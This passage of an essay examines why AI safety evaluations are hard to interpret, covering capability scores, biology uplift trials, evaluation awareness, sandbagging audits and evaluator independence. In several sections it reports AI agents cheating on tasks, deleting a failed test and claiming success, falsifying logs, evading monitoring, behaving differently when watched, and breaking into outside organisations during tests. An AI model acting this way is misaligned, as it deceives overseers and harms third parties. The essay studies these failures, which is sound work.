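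METR still judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, which together suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models. OpenAI agreed that Sol was below Critical and also placed it below the less severe "High" threshold. The two organisations did not reach opposite verdicts, even though the highest estimate was about 24 times the lowest, because they relied on evidence outside the time-horizon test. Someone who distrusted OpenAI's scores, or expected a sudden jump in capability, would have no reason to change their mind based on METR's three figures.

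OpenAI's summary of the evaluation omits all three figures. OpenAI reports that METR did not consider the measurement robust and links to METR's account. This is a defensible way to treat unreliable numbers, but it also keeps the most alarming one out of the system card.

The cheating has been as hard to interpret as the scores. OpenAI thinks it may reflect better instruction-following and training that made the model more persistent. METR was reassured that the company had detected and disclosed such overt misbehaviour, because this suggested that it would also notice something worse. METR added that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, since that model could have learned to evade detection. By this reasoning, a rise or fall in cheating has no obvious meaning without further evidence.

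### From the laboratory to an outbreak

In biology, evaluators also have to relate a safe experiment to a real attack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work. The researchers gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt tasks modelled on building a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet without AI, while the rest could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters turned off. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

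The main outcome, which the researchers had registered in advance, was whether a participant grew human cells, assembled pieces of DNA and produced a relatively safe virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

A company could quote this as proof that AI gives would-be bioterrorists no help. A critic could point out that, in the same paper, the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The critic could also cite an analysis the researchers added afterwards, which pooled evidence from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. But the 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered the success rate by a quarter or more than doubled it.

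The main result was weak because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, at the success rate they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the account by Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says that one or two lucky participants could swing the result. A calculation from the raw counts shows that the results are only about 2.6 times as likely if AI made no difference as if it doubled the success rate, using the best-fitting baseline rate for each possibility. The results are much better evidence against the very large effect the researchers had planned for.

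Whether the difference was statistically significant also depended on which participants were counted. Among all participants, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual standard of significance. Among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. Both comparisons are legitimate, because counting everyone preserves the random assignment, while counting regular attenders comes closer to measuring what AI does for people who persist.

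Hong and colleagues also changed the definition of success after the laboratory work had ended, cutting the amount of virus required to a fifth of the original figure. They did so before learning which participants had used AI, so they could not have known which group the change would favour. Without that precaution, this reasonable change would have been open to suspicion.

Even a precise result would have needed interpretation. The trial gave participants an equipped laboratory and simplified some of the work, so the result would overstate what a beginner could do alone. But participants had only four hours of training in using AI, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the models to examine, and newer models may be better, all of which would make the result too reassuring. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), says nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate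 or underestimate AI's effects in the real world.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by contrast, compared beginners with and without AI on eight sets of computer-based problems relevant to biological weapons, and found that AI helped substantially. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the study, says that beginners with AI outperformed trained experts on several of the sets. The two studies are compatible because this one tested knowledge and analysis, while the other also required people to keep cells alive and handle tiny quantities of liquid. Which study is the better guide to danger depends on whether lack of knowledge or lack of manual skill would hold back a real attacker more, and neither study measured that.

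### What the threshold means

Hong and colleagues note that there is no consensus on how much help to a beginner counts as meaningful, which matters if a threshold depends on that word. If AI really does make success 1.4 times as likely, one evaluator could call that a meaningful increase, while another could disagree because success would still be rare.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds have the same difficulty. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". One way to reach Critical is to develop working attacks on unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". In one of OpenAI's tests, Sol spent days looking for flaws in widely used, well-defended software. It found credible flaws and gained partial control in some cases, but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI treated this as evidence that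 Sol was High but not Critical. That is a natural reading, since partial control falls well short of what Critical requires. But if a model completed attacks on three such systems after a person redirected it once, evaluators would have to decide whether three is "many" and whether one redirection counts as intervention.

Leicht calls this kind of dispute the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that can look like either animal. Evaluations often find that a model does something dangerous under particular conditions. People who were already worried focus on the dangerous act, while others focus on the conditions and object that the evaluators prompted it. He thinks both readings can be too simple, because a dangerous ability may just follow from general improvement, and people outside the laboratory will also give models bad prompts. As long as both readings remain plausible, he argues,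 the two sides will struggle to agree on a threshold.

### Why weak evidence leaves the verdict to prior belief

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes the problem precise. The strength of a test result is its likelihood ratio, meaning how many times as likely the result would be if the model were dangerous as if it were safe. To update a belief, one multiplies the odds of danger by that ratio:

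odds after the test = odds before the test × likelihood ratio

Suppose two officials must decide whether to restrict a model, and each would do so if they thought the chance that it is dangerous was above 20%. Before the test, a relaxed official puts that chance at 5%, or odds of 1 to 19, and a worried official puts it at 30%, or odds of 3 to 7. The test then gives a result that is 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous as if it is safe. The relaxed official's odds rise to 1.5 to 19, a probability of about 7%, and the worried official's rise to 4.5 to 7, or about 39%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about restricting the model because they started with different estimates.

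A result with a likelihood ratio of 50 would raise their estimates to about 72% and 96%. They would still disagree about how great the danger is, but both would act.

In this example, any ratio between about 0.58 and 4.75 leaves the officials on opposite sides of the threshold, so their starting beliefs determine the decision. An evaluator can also change the decision by reading the evidence slightly differently. A ratio of 4 raises the relaxed official's probability to 17%, which is too low to act on, while a ratio of 5 raises it to 21%, which is enough. Because the treatment of cheating can multiply a score by 24, it would be hard to prove that either reading was dishonest.

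The threshold matters as much as the starting belief. With evidence worth 1.5, neither official would act if the threshold were 40%, and both would if it were 5%. Testing can't determine the right threshold, because that depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A threshold of 20% is right for someone who thinks that missing a real danger is four times as bad as restricting a safe model. That judgement belongs to leaders, and an evaluator who makes it for them may report an acceptable risk as a low one.

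Starting beliefs do differ this much. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that experts disagree on the probability of severe harm from AI and that AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. A forecasting study of the biology trial, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues), asked 77 people for the chance that humans would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The respondents were specialists in biosecurity or virology and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. The middle half of their answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

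Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's result. The result surprised most of them, since the median forecast was that 27% of the AI group would succeed. Still, 30 left their estimate of the risk unchanged, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A person who made that change would be treating the trial as evidence for safety with a likelihood ratio of about 1.5.

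The range of answers also became notably narrower, which suggests that evidence can bring people's estimates closer together even when it barely changes the median. But respondents had seen one another's forecasts as well as the trial result, so Parry and colleagues cannot say how much of the convergence the trial produced. When respondents were asked to suppose that a future trial found AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose only from 0.3% to 0.7%. Strong evidence that AI helps beginners in a laboratory would still be fairly weak evidence about the risk of an outbreak, which depends on much besides laboratory skill.

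### Whether evaluators can settle the matter by testing again

Analysts could not replay the night in the Gulf of Tonkin to see whether a second attack took place, but AI evaluators can give a model the same task a hundred times, repair a faulty test, or change one condition and keep the rest the same. This difference is a serious objection to any comparison between the two fields, because weak evidence from separate tests can add up to strong evidence. Ten independent tests, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, have a combined ratio of about 58, which would be enough to make both officials act.

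The objection holds for many capabilities. METR can close the loopholes that Sol exploited and run the tasks again. In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake in its time-horizon method had lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. It could make that correction without waiting for later events to reveal the error. Repeated trials can also produce a success that settles whether a model has a capability, as the 1962 photographs of Cuba settled whether Soviet missiles were there. If a model writes a working attack on well-defended software and other people can run it, leaders can still dispute how much the capability matters, but they cannot plausibly deny that the model has it.

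Repeated failures are less conclusive, because the model may lack the ability or the evaluators may not have found the right tools and instructions. Repeating a test reduces the effect of chance but does not correct a flaw that every run shares. If Sol uses a loophole in a task a hundred times, evaluators learn that it will take the shortcut, but not whether it could have done the task without it.

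Some tests are also too slow to repeat before a decision. The biology trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. In the METR post, one of its researchers writes that companies typically have a few days to a few weeks between the end of training and a planned release. He proposes running such trials about every six months to check the quicker tests. This would improve the evidence over time, but an executive deciding on a release next week would still have to rely on a trial of older models. Researchers also can't stage an outbreak to find out how well laboratory success predicts one.

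The objection is weakest for dispositions, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in every repetition of it.

Testing again also gives people more results to choose from. METR published all three estimates for Sol, but an evaluator could run the same three analyses and publish only the one a leader would like. Choosing the scoring rule beforehand makes this harder. Hong and colleagues had registered their main endpoint, so they could not quietly replace it with the cell-growing result after seeing the figures. METR also had a standard rule, which was to count cheating as failure, and applying it gave 11.3 hours. METR then decided it could not trust that figure because Sol had cheated too often.

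## Why is a verdict about a model's dispositions so hard to check?

Repeating a test reveals more about what a model can do than about what it tends to do. One success proves a capability, but a claim that a model has a good disposition covers everything it would do, including in situations nobody has tried. Evaluators can search for a counterexample, but failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

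In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research work inside the company for four months to assess whether its models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, or "subvert" them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) lists the four claims Apollo will examine. Three are claims that something is absent: training did not encourage subversion, strong tests do not bring it out, and models have not attempted it during internal use. A single record of a model sabotaging its monitor would refute the last of these, but finding no such record supports it only as far as the records are complete. The fourth claim, that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion, is easier to test because Apollo could plant examples and count how many the monitors catch.

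A verdict that a model lacks a dangerous capability is also a claim of absence. But evaluators can push the model as hard as they like, because any success counts as evidence of the capability, however they obtained it. Pushing hard for bad behaviour is less informative, because people can reasonably disagree about whether the evaluators uncovered a tendency or created one.

### What a thousand clean runs prove

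Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *p* of its uses, and evaluators run 1,000 independent tests that resemble those uses. The chance that every run is clean is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself 1,000 times. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A thousand clean runs are compatible with a misbehaviour rate as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad acts in a million uses. Lowering that upper bound to one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero, but the test cannot show that.

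| True rate of misbehaviour | Chance that 1,000 runs are all clean | Expected bad acts in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 10 |

The clean record almost rules out a rate of 1 in 100. But it is about 0.9 times as likely at a rate of 1 in 10,000 as at a rate of zero, so it barely distinguishes the two. Two officials who disagree about whether a model will occasionally do something disastrous would therefore disagree almost as much after the test as before it. A hundred bad acts would be a nuisance if they were exaggerated progress reports, but could be very serious if they were attempts to disable a monitoring system.

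Common misbehaviour is much easier to measure. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) and her colleagues at Transluce, which investigates the behaviour of AI systems, studied 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. They found severe cases of evading monitoring in around 2% of sessions, and severe cases of misrepresenting success in about as many. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then announced that it had converted the whole set. At a rate of 2%, a thousand representative test sessions should produce about 20 cases, so evaluators could quickly disprove a developer's claim that its model never did this.

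The calculation assumes the runs are independent. If evaluators run ten scenarios a hundred times each, and a model's behaviour depends mainly on the scenario, they have closer to ten tests than a thousand. Ten clean tests give an upper bound of 26%.

It also assumes that the tests resemble real use, though they are only proxies for it, as OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) acknowledges. If a model behaves differently in tests than in real use, no number of clean test runs can show how it will behave in real use.

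### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can detect some of it by reading the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that it had increased during part of the capabilities training of OpenAI's o3 model. At the start of that stage, o3 recognized alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, in 2% of samples, and by the end it recognized them in 20.6%.

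*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that the increase came before any safety training, during a stage in which OpenAI had not trained the model on alignment tests. The model never described capability tests as alignment tests, so it was not simply calling every test an alignment test. The earlier work had also established that this recognition affected how often the model misbehaved.

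Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked the models which was which. Given one record of each kind, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time and the strongest about 89%, compared with 50% for guessing. In each closed-source family, the newest model did best. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

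These figures measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked, not how often it considers the question unprompted. They also depend on method. A fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to eight percentage points, and about 11% of the variation in scores came from which model had produced the records of real use. Li and colleagues note that evaluation awareness has no well-defined ground truth, so measures of it, which are used to check the tests, share the tests' weakness.

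A model can behave worse in a test than in real use, even when it often recognises the test. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how well six OpenAI models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models stated that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

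The results depended on what a model thought the test was measuring. Attempts in which the model correctly inferred that it should respect warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time. Some models instead inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, so they disregarded the warnings, and only 22.8% of those attempts succeeded. Hsu and Arnesen then changed the instructions to check whether these inferences caused the difference. Telling the models that they were being tested made no significant difference, but naming the right objective substantially improved the results, and naming the wrong one substantially worsened them. The study covers only six models, and the researchers could only approximately match tests to real situations.

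Other results show the more familiar pattern, in which a model behaves better when told it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at a task, but in only 7% when an added line said that the task belonged to a benchmark that measures agents' behaviour. The same line hardly changed the rate for Fable 5.1, the previous model, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. The line also hinted at what the benchmark was measuring, which may be why it had more effect than the plain statement that Hsu and Arnesen used.

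Ten mostly older models followed a rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers, according to a preprint described in Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched*. The average difference ranged from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models. The tests used hypothetical dilemmas with two options, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة* reports that the order of the options affected some of the differences.

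Evaluation awareness therefore makes a test result less reliable without showing whether the result is too high or too low. An executive can cite Hsu and Arnesen to argue that tests overstate the danger, and a critic can cite the Fable result to argue that they understate it. Both measurements are real, but neither shows how a different model would behave in a different test.

Improvement is also hard to interpret. In one scenario, evaluators gave o3 readings that exceeded a permitted limit and watched whether it would falsify the log. Between the end of its capabilities training and its release, the rate of bad behaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The share of samples in which the model wrote about how people might score or oversee it also fell, from 54.9% to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya think it may have learned either to behave well for good reasons or to leave such thoughts out of its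 written reasoning. They were still working on a way to tell the difference. Someone who wants to reassure the public will prefer the first explanation, while someone who wants to raise the alarm can defend the second even if the model passes every later test.

Evaluators can decline to give a verdict. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess an advanced model's alignment because the model remarked so often that it was being tested that the results would not be reliable. This was honest, but it left whoever had to decide on the model's release without an outside verdict.

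A better response may be to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a method for predicting how often a model will misbehave after release. The method did substantially better than simpler forecasts for kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Models also suspected a test about as rarely in these simulations as in real use. A developer can compare such a forecast with what happens after release, which makes it an important exception to the claim that verdicts about dispositions have no ground truth. But the method can't reliably predict acts too rare to appear in the simulation. Infobae adds that even a simulation built from real conversations can look artificial if the simulated software gives inconsistent replies, and that a setting realistic enough for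 one generation of models may not be realistic enough for the next.

### Planting a flaw to score the auditors

Researchers can also create the ground truth themselves by training a model to have a particular flaw, as Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They can then ask auditors to investigate the model and score their findings against the known flaw.

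*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) applied this idea to sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. One team prepared some models that sandbagged and others that were simply weak, and another team tried to tell them apart. According to a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, the auditors could not do so consistently by studying the models' answers or using simple methods of looking inside them. Further training on the tasks reliably restored the sandbagging models' full performance, but it also improved the weak models, so an auditor who treated improvement as proof of sandbagging would wrongly accuse some of them.

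In August 2026, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* recounts, Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of the tasks were faulty or impossible, and therefore likely to reward cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, did no worse than the normal model on ordinary alignment tests. It refused to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. But when the researchers told the model they would grade the task and let it see the grader, they could get it to do things it had otherwise refused, which an auditor using only the ordinary tests would have missed.

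Testing auditors on planted flaws gives an error rate, which most evaluations lack. Suppose auditors have found three-quarters of planted flaws without any false alarms, and an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model has such a flaw. If the auditors find nothing, that chance falls to about 6%. But the error rate may not apply to flaws that nobody planted. If the auditors would find only a quarter of those, the chance falls only to about 16%. Nobody can measure the rate for natural flaws without already knowing which models have them.

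### Looking inside the model

If evaluators could read a model's internal processes, they might not have to rely on its behaviour during a test. Heidari and colleagues studied six models whose inner workings are open to researchers. In all six, they found a pattern of internal activity that distinguished prompts addressed to a tester from prompts addressed to an ordinary user. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's written answers gave no hint that it recognised a test, and the strength of the internal pattern barely predicted which answers did give one.

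Models may recognise many tests without mentioning it, in which case counting explicit remarks gives only a lower bound. Or the signal may partly reflect something else, since benchmark questions differ from ordinary conversation in style as well as purpose. The researchers found that artificially strengthening the signal made models mention tests more often, so it has some connection with the behaviour. But the signal doesn't show how a model would have acted if it had not recognised the test.

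In Anthropic's more elaborate version, an AI investigator examines a model's internal activity during an automated audit, and an AI judge scores how far recognition of the test shaped what the model did. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2. The judge linked recognition of the test to a specific choice in 43% of the audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the audit was too generous, too harsh or about right.

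Internal evidence can also count against a model that seems blameless. *Section 4a*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports that researchers regularly found internal signs of concealment while the model was breaking rules, even when its written reasoning contained none. Written reasoning is therefore a weaker basis for clearing a model. But researchers had to interpret the internal signs, and they have no record of the model's actual intentions against which to check their interpretation. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has warned that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

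### What the incidents of 2026 showed

Real misconduct is the closest thing to an independent check on a verdict, because it happens whether or not evaluators expected it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Kumari writes that the models had become focused on solving the evaluation and tried to obtain information about it. The same month, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

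These incidents refute any claim that the models would never act outside their permitted limits, but they don't as easily refute a verdict that the risk was low, because unlikely events sometimes happen. Readers could have checked the verdict against the incidents if it had given an expected rate or listed the situations it covered. Without either, its defenders can call a break-in bad luck, and its critics can call it proof of negligence.

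Both sets of incidents happened while evaluators were asking models to attack computer systems, which leaves room to dispute what went wrong. A company could blame a badly built test environment, since the models were doing roughly what it had asked, but in the wrong place. But a trustworthy agent would presumably have stopped when it reached systems it had no permission to attack. Hacker Opus's behavior suggests that both explanations could be partly right. Astral Codex Ten reports that it also chose to hack in a simulation of the conditions at Hugging Face, although it behaved normally when it wasn't being graded. An earlier verdict could therefore have been right about how a model behaves with ordinary users but missed how it behaves when it is trying to pass a test.

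Claude Mythos Preview offers a clearer check on a particular verdict. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that the model had reached "unprecedented levels of reliability and alignment" (quoted in *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*). Before staff could use it as an agent, several teams spent 24 hours running about a dozen kinds of assessment. According to *Section 4a*, they found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, but they missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged only later. Anthropic found the miss itself. The miss is not evidence of a slanted verdict, because a day of testing could easily overlook rare behaviour without anyone wanting it to.

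Anthropic (2026) also published a separate report on the model's alignment risks. Three days later it revised the report to clarify that certain passages covered risks from the kinds of failure already identified in Mythos Preview, not all future alignment risks. This made the claim more accurate but harder to refute, because a new kind of failure would not contradict it. The break-ins disclosed in July cannot show that the April verdict was wrong either, because they involved a later Mythos model.

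In July 2026 OpenAI said it had paused internal use of a new model, built for long tasks, after the model misbehaved. It then turned the observed failures into tests, and found that models that did better on these tests also behaved more safely in use. OpenAI argued that tests are most useful when they match the kind and length of work a model will actually do. The incidents supplied some of the ground truth that earlier testing had lacked, but only for failures that someone had noticed.

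Even a well-documented incident can leave a model's disposition unclear. OpenAI has described an agent that turned off security alerts after a user told it not to send messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Infobae reports that the agent interpreted the instruction as covering monitoring notices too, which would make this a misunderstanding. But the alert system would have shown the same thing if the agent had turned off the alerts to avoid oversight.

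### Secrets and mysteries

Intelligence officers also distinguish mysteries from secrets, which are facts that somebody knows and is hiding. Gregory Treverton's example of a puzzle, in his foreword to *Sensemaking* (2011), is the number of nuclear missiles the Soviet Union had. That number was a secret, and a spy could have stolen it, but not Moscow's response to a crisis that had not happened, which was a mystery.

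Nobody knows a model's disposition, so it is not a secret in this sense. The developer has no file that records it, and asking the model only produces more behaviour to interpret. But it is less mysterious than a foreign leader's intentions, because evaluators can rerun the model in the same situation. They can therefore solve the puzzle of how often it falsifies a particular log. Whether it will behave well over the next year is closer to a mystery, because the answer depends on requests nobody has made yet and tools the model doesn't yet have. Evaluators usually reach a verdict on the second question using evidence about the first. That inference requires judgement, which a leader's preference could influence.

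Joseph Nye, who once chaired the council that produces joint American intelligence estimates, saw the same gap in his own work. *The Politicization of Intelligence* quotes him as writing that there is "often enough evidence to indict, rarely enough to convict". He thought estimates had to go beyond the facts because leaders could not always wait for more.

If mysteries leave more room for preference, leaders should have distorted assessments of an adversary's intentions more often than counts of its weapons. The cases that Rovner and Pillar describe do not show this. The best-documented one, the dispute over enemy strength in Vietnam, was about a count, while the estimates that Johnson's officials left alone in 1964 were about the future of Asia. Team B concentrated on Soviet intentions, but its claims about missiles were distorted too. These cases are hand-picked and too few to show which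 kind of assessment leaders distorted more often. But if leaders put pressure on whichever assessments they need for a public argument, as Rovner holds, a number may often be more useful to them than a judgment about somebody's motives.

The two kinds of question are also hard to separate. Whether Iraq had banned weapons was a puzzle, but an official commission, quoted by RAND, a research organisation, concluded that analysts had been "too wedded to their assumptions about Saddam's intentions". AI evaluators can make a similar mistake if they assume that a model was trying to do well and so treat its low score as a sign of weakness.

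Even after the fact, claims about capabilities are easier to check than claims about aims or dispositions. The Soviet Union never deployed the SS-16, so historians can say that Team B was wrong about it, but they still can't judge as confidently what the panel said about Soviet aims. A company that understates what its model can do risks having a rival or a customer demonstrate the capability soon afterward. If it overstates how well disposed the model is, it may not be corrected until people notice the model behaving badly, and even then it can say that the circumstances were unusual.

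## Does depending on the developer change what an evaluator reports?

Outsiders need the developer's help to check a verdict before a model causes trouble, because the developer has the model and decides who sees it early. This gives evaluators a reason to be lenient, but it doesn't prove that they are. In the intelligence cases, dependence on a leader did not predict when pressure came. Research on other auditors provides stronger evidence. In one randomized experiment, auditors became far more truthful under new rules that stopped the firms they inspected from choosing and paying them. Nobody appears to have run a comparable experiment on AI evaluators, so the argument that they are lenient rests mainly on the terms they accept.

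### What a developer controls

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the evaluators can use their own judgement and publish their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies their resources. Evaluators must also be able to repeat their tests and continue the work over time.

| What the evaluator depends on | How it could bend the report |
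|---|---|
| Permission to test | The developer can leave out a sceptical evaluator, or withhold the version of the model that would reveal a problem |
| Time allowed | Evaluators who run out of time find less, and truthfully report less |
| Payment | An evaluator may soften a finding to keep a client |
| Confidentiality terms | A contract can stop the evaluator from publishing a finding, or from saying how limited the test was |
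| The developer's right to review a draft | Corrections of fact can turn into changes of emphasis |
| Equity | Evaluators who own shares in the developer lose money if a bad finding lowers the price |
| Future employment | Staff who hope to work for the developer may avoid embarrassing it |
| Hope of being invited back | An evaluator may hold back criticism of this model in order to see the next one |

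Giving evaluators less time makes it easier to say that they found nothing alarming, even if nobody could bribe them. In a quarter of the time they can do only a quarter of the test runs, so the highest misbehaviour rate compatible with a clean record is about four times as high. They also put less effort into drawing out the model's capabilities, which tends to lower its scores.

The form of funding matters as well as the amount. Adan and colleagues treat a charitable grant as under the evaluator's control while it lasts, but computing credits as only partly under its control, because the provider can withdraw them. An evaluator with charitable funding can therefore still be exposed to pressure from a developer if it runs its tests on that developer's credits.

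An evaluator's hope of being invited back is the closest parallel to the indirect pressure Pillar describes among intelligence analysts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators need good relations with developers to see future models, so they may feel pressure to avoid damaging findings even if the developer never asks them to.

An evaluator who works inside the programme it evaluates depends heavily on that programme. A developer's safety staff are paid by the company, may own shares in it, and may be judging safeguards that their colleagues built. The American command in Saigon was in a similar position in 1967, when it counted the enemy forces it was supposed to be wearing down. Outside firms can end up in this position too. Brundage and colleagues note that Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, paid its auditor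 Arthur Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so Andersen was auditing work it had helped design.

Insiders know more about a model than outside evaluators do. According to Brundage and colleagues, outside evaluators rarely if ever see a model's training data or even basic documents about how the developer trained it. An evaluator who leaves the company gains independence but loses much of this knowledge.

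### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to have their pollution audited by private firms, which the plants chose and paid. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator to test whether this arrangement affected the audits, and reported it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

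The experiment covered 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, and in the second year these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers also had pollution re-measured at plants under the old system, to compare those auditors' reports with the actual chimney emissions.

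Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer count on a clean report.

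The regulator learned almost nothing from the old audits. Out of every 100 plants, the auditors passed 93. If every violation they reported was real, 52 of those 93 were over the limit, so a pass lowered the chance that a plant was breaking the law only from 59% to 56%.

The experiment shows that the new rules together made auditors more honest, but not how much each rule contributed. Central payment removed a reason to please the plant, while the repeat measurements made lying risky. If auditors became more honest mainly because they feared being caught, changing who pays AI evaluators would achieve little unless somebody also repeated their tests.

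The result also casts some doubt on the idea that leaders need ambiguous evidence to get a slanted report. Pollution readings are numbers, yet the auditors misreported them by a wide margin in their clients' favour. Pillar's analysts found it easiest to refuse demands for an outright falsehood, but these auditors seem to have supplied falsehoods routinely. Under the old system, they had little reason to expect anyone to repeat their measurements. Ambiguity may therefore matter less for producing a slanted report than for protecting its author if someone checks it later.

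### Who pays for a credit rating

Credit rating agencies grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Investors once paid for the grades, but Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011) used the four-year gap to study how the change affected the grades.

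A study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. After S&P began charging them, its ratings rose until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed. S&P's ratings rose relative to Moody's, so a general change in how agencies rated bonds could not explain the rise. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating. The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. It saved an issuer about $51,000 a year in interest, in 1974 dollars.

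This distortion is much smaller than the one in Gujarat, and it may not be a distortion at all. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, their ratings became more accurate and timely predictors of default than those of agencies that investors paid. The higher ratings may therefore have reflected better information, possibly because a company paying for a rating also tells the agency more about itself. But better information alone would not easily explain why ratings rose only where the agency had most to gain, unless those issuers also happened to be the most forthcoming.

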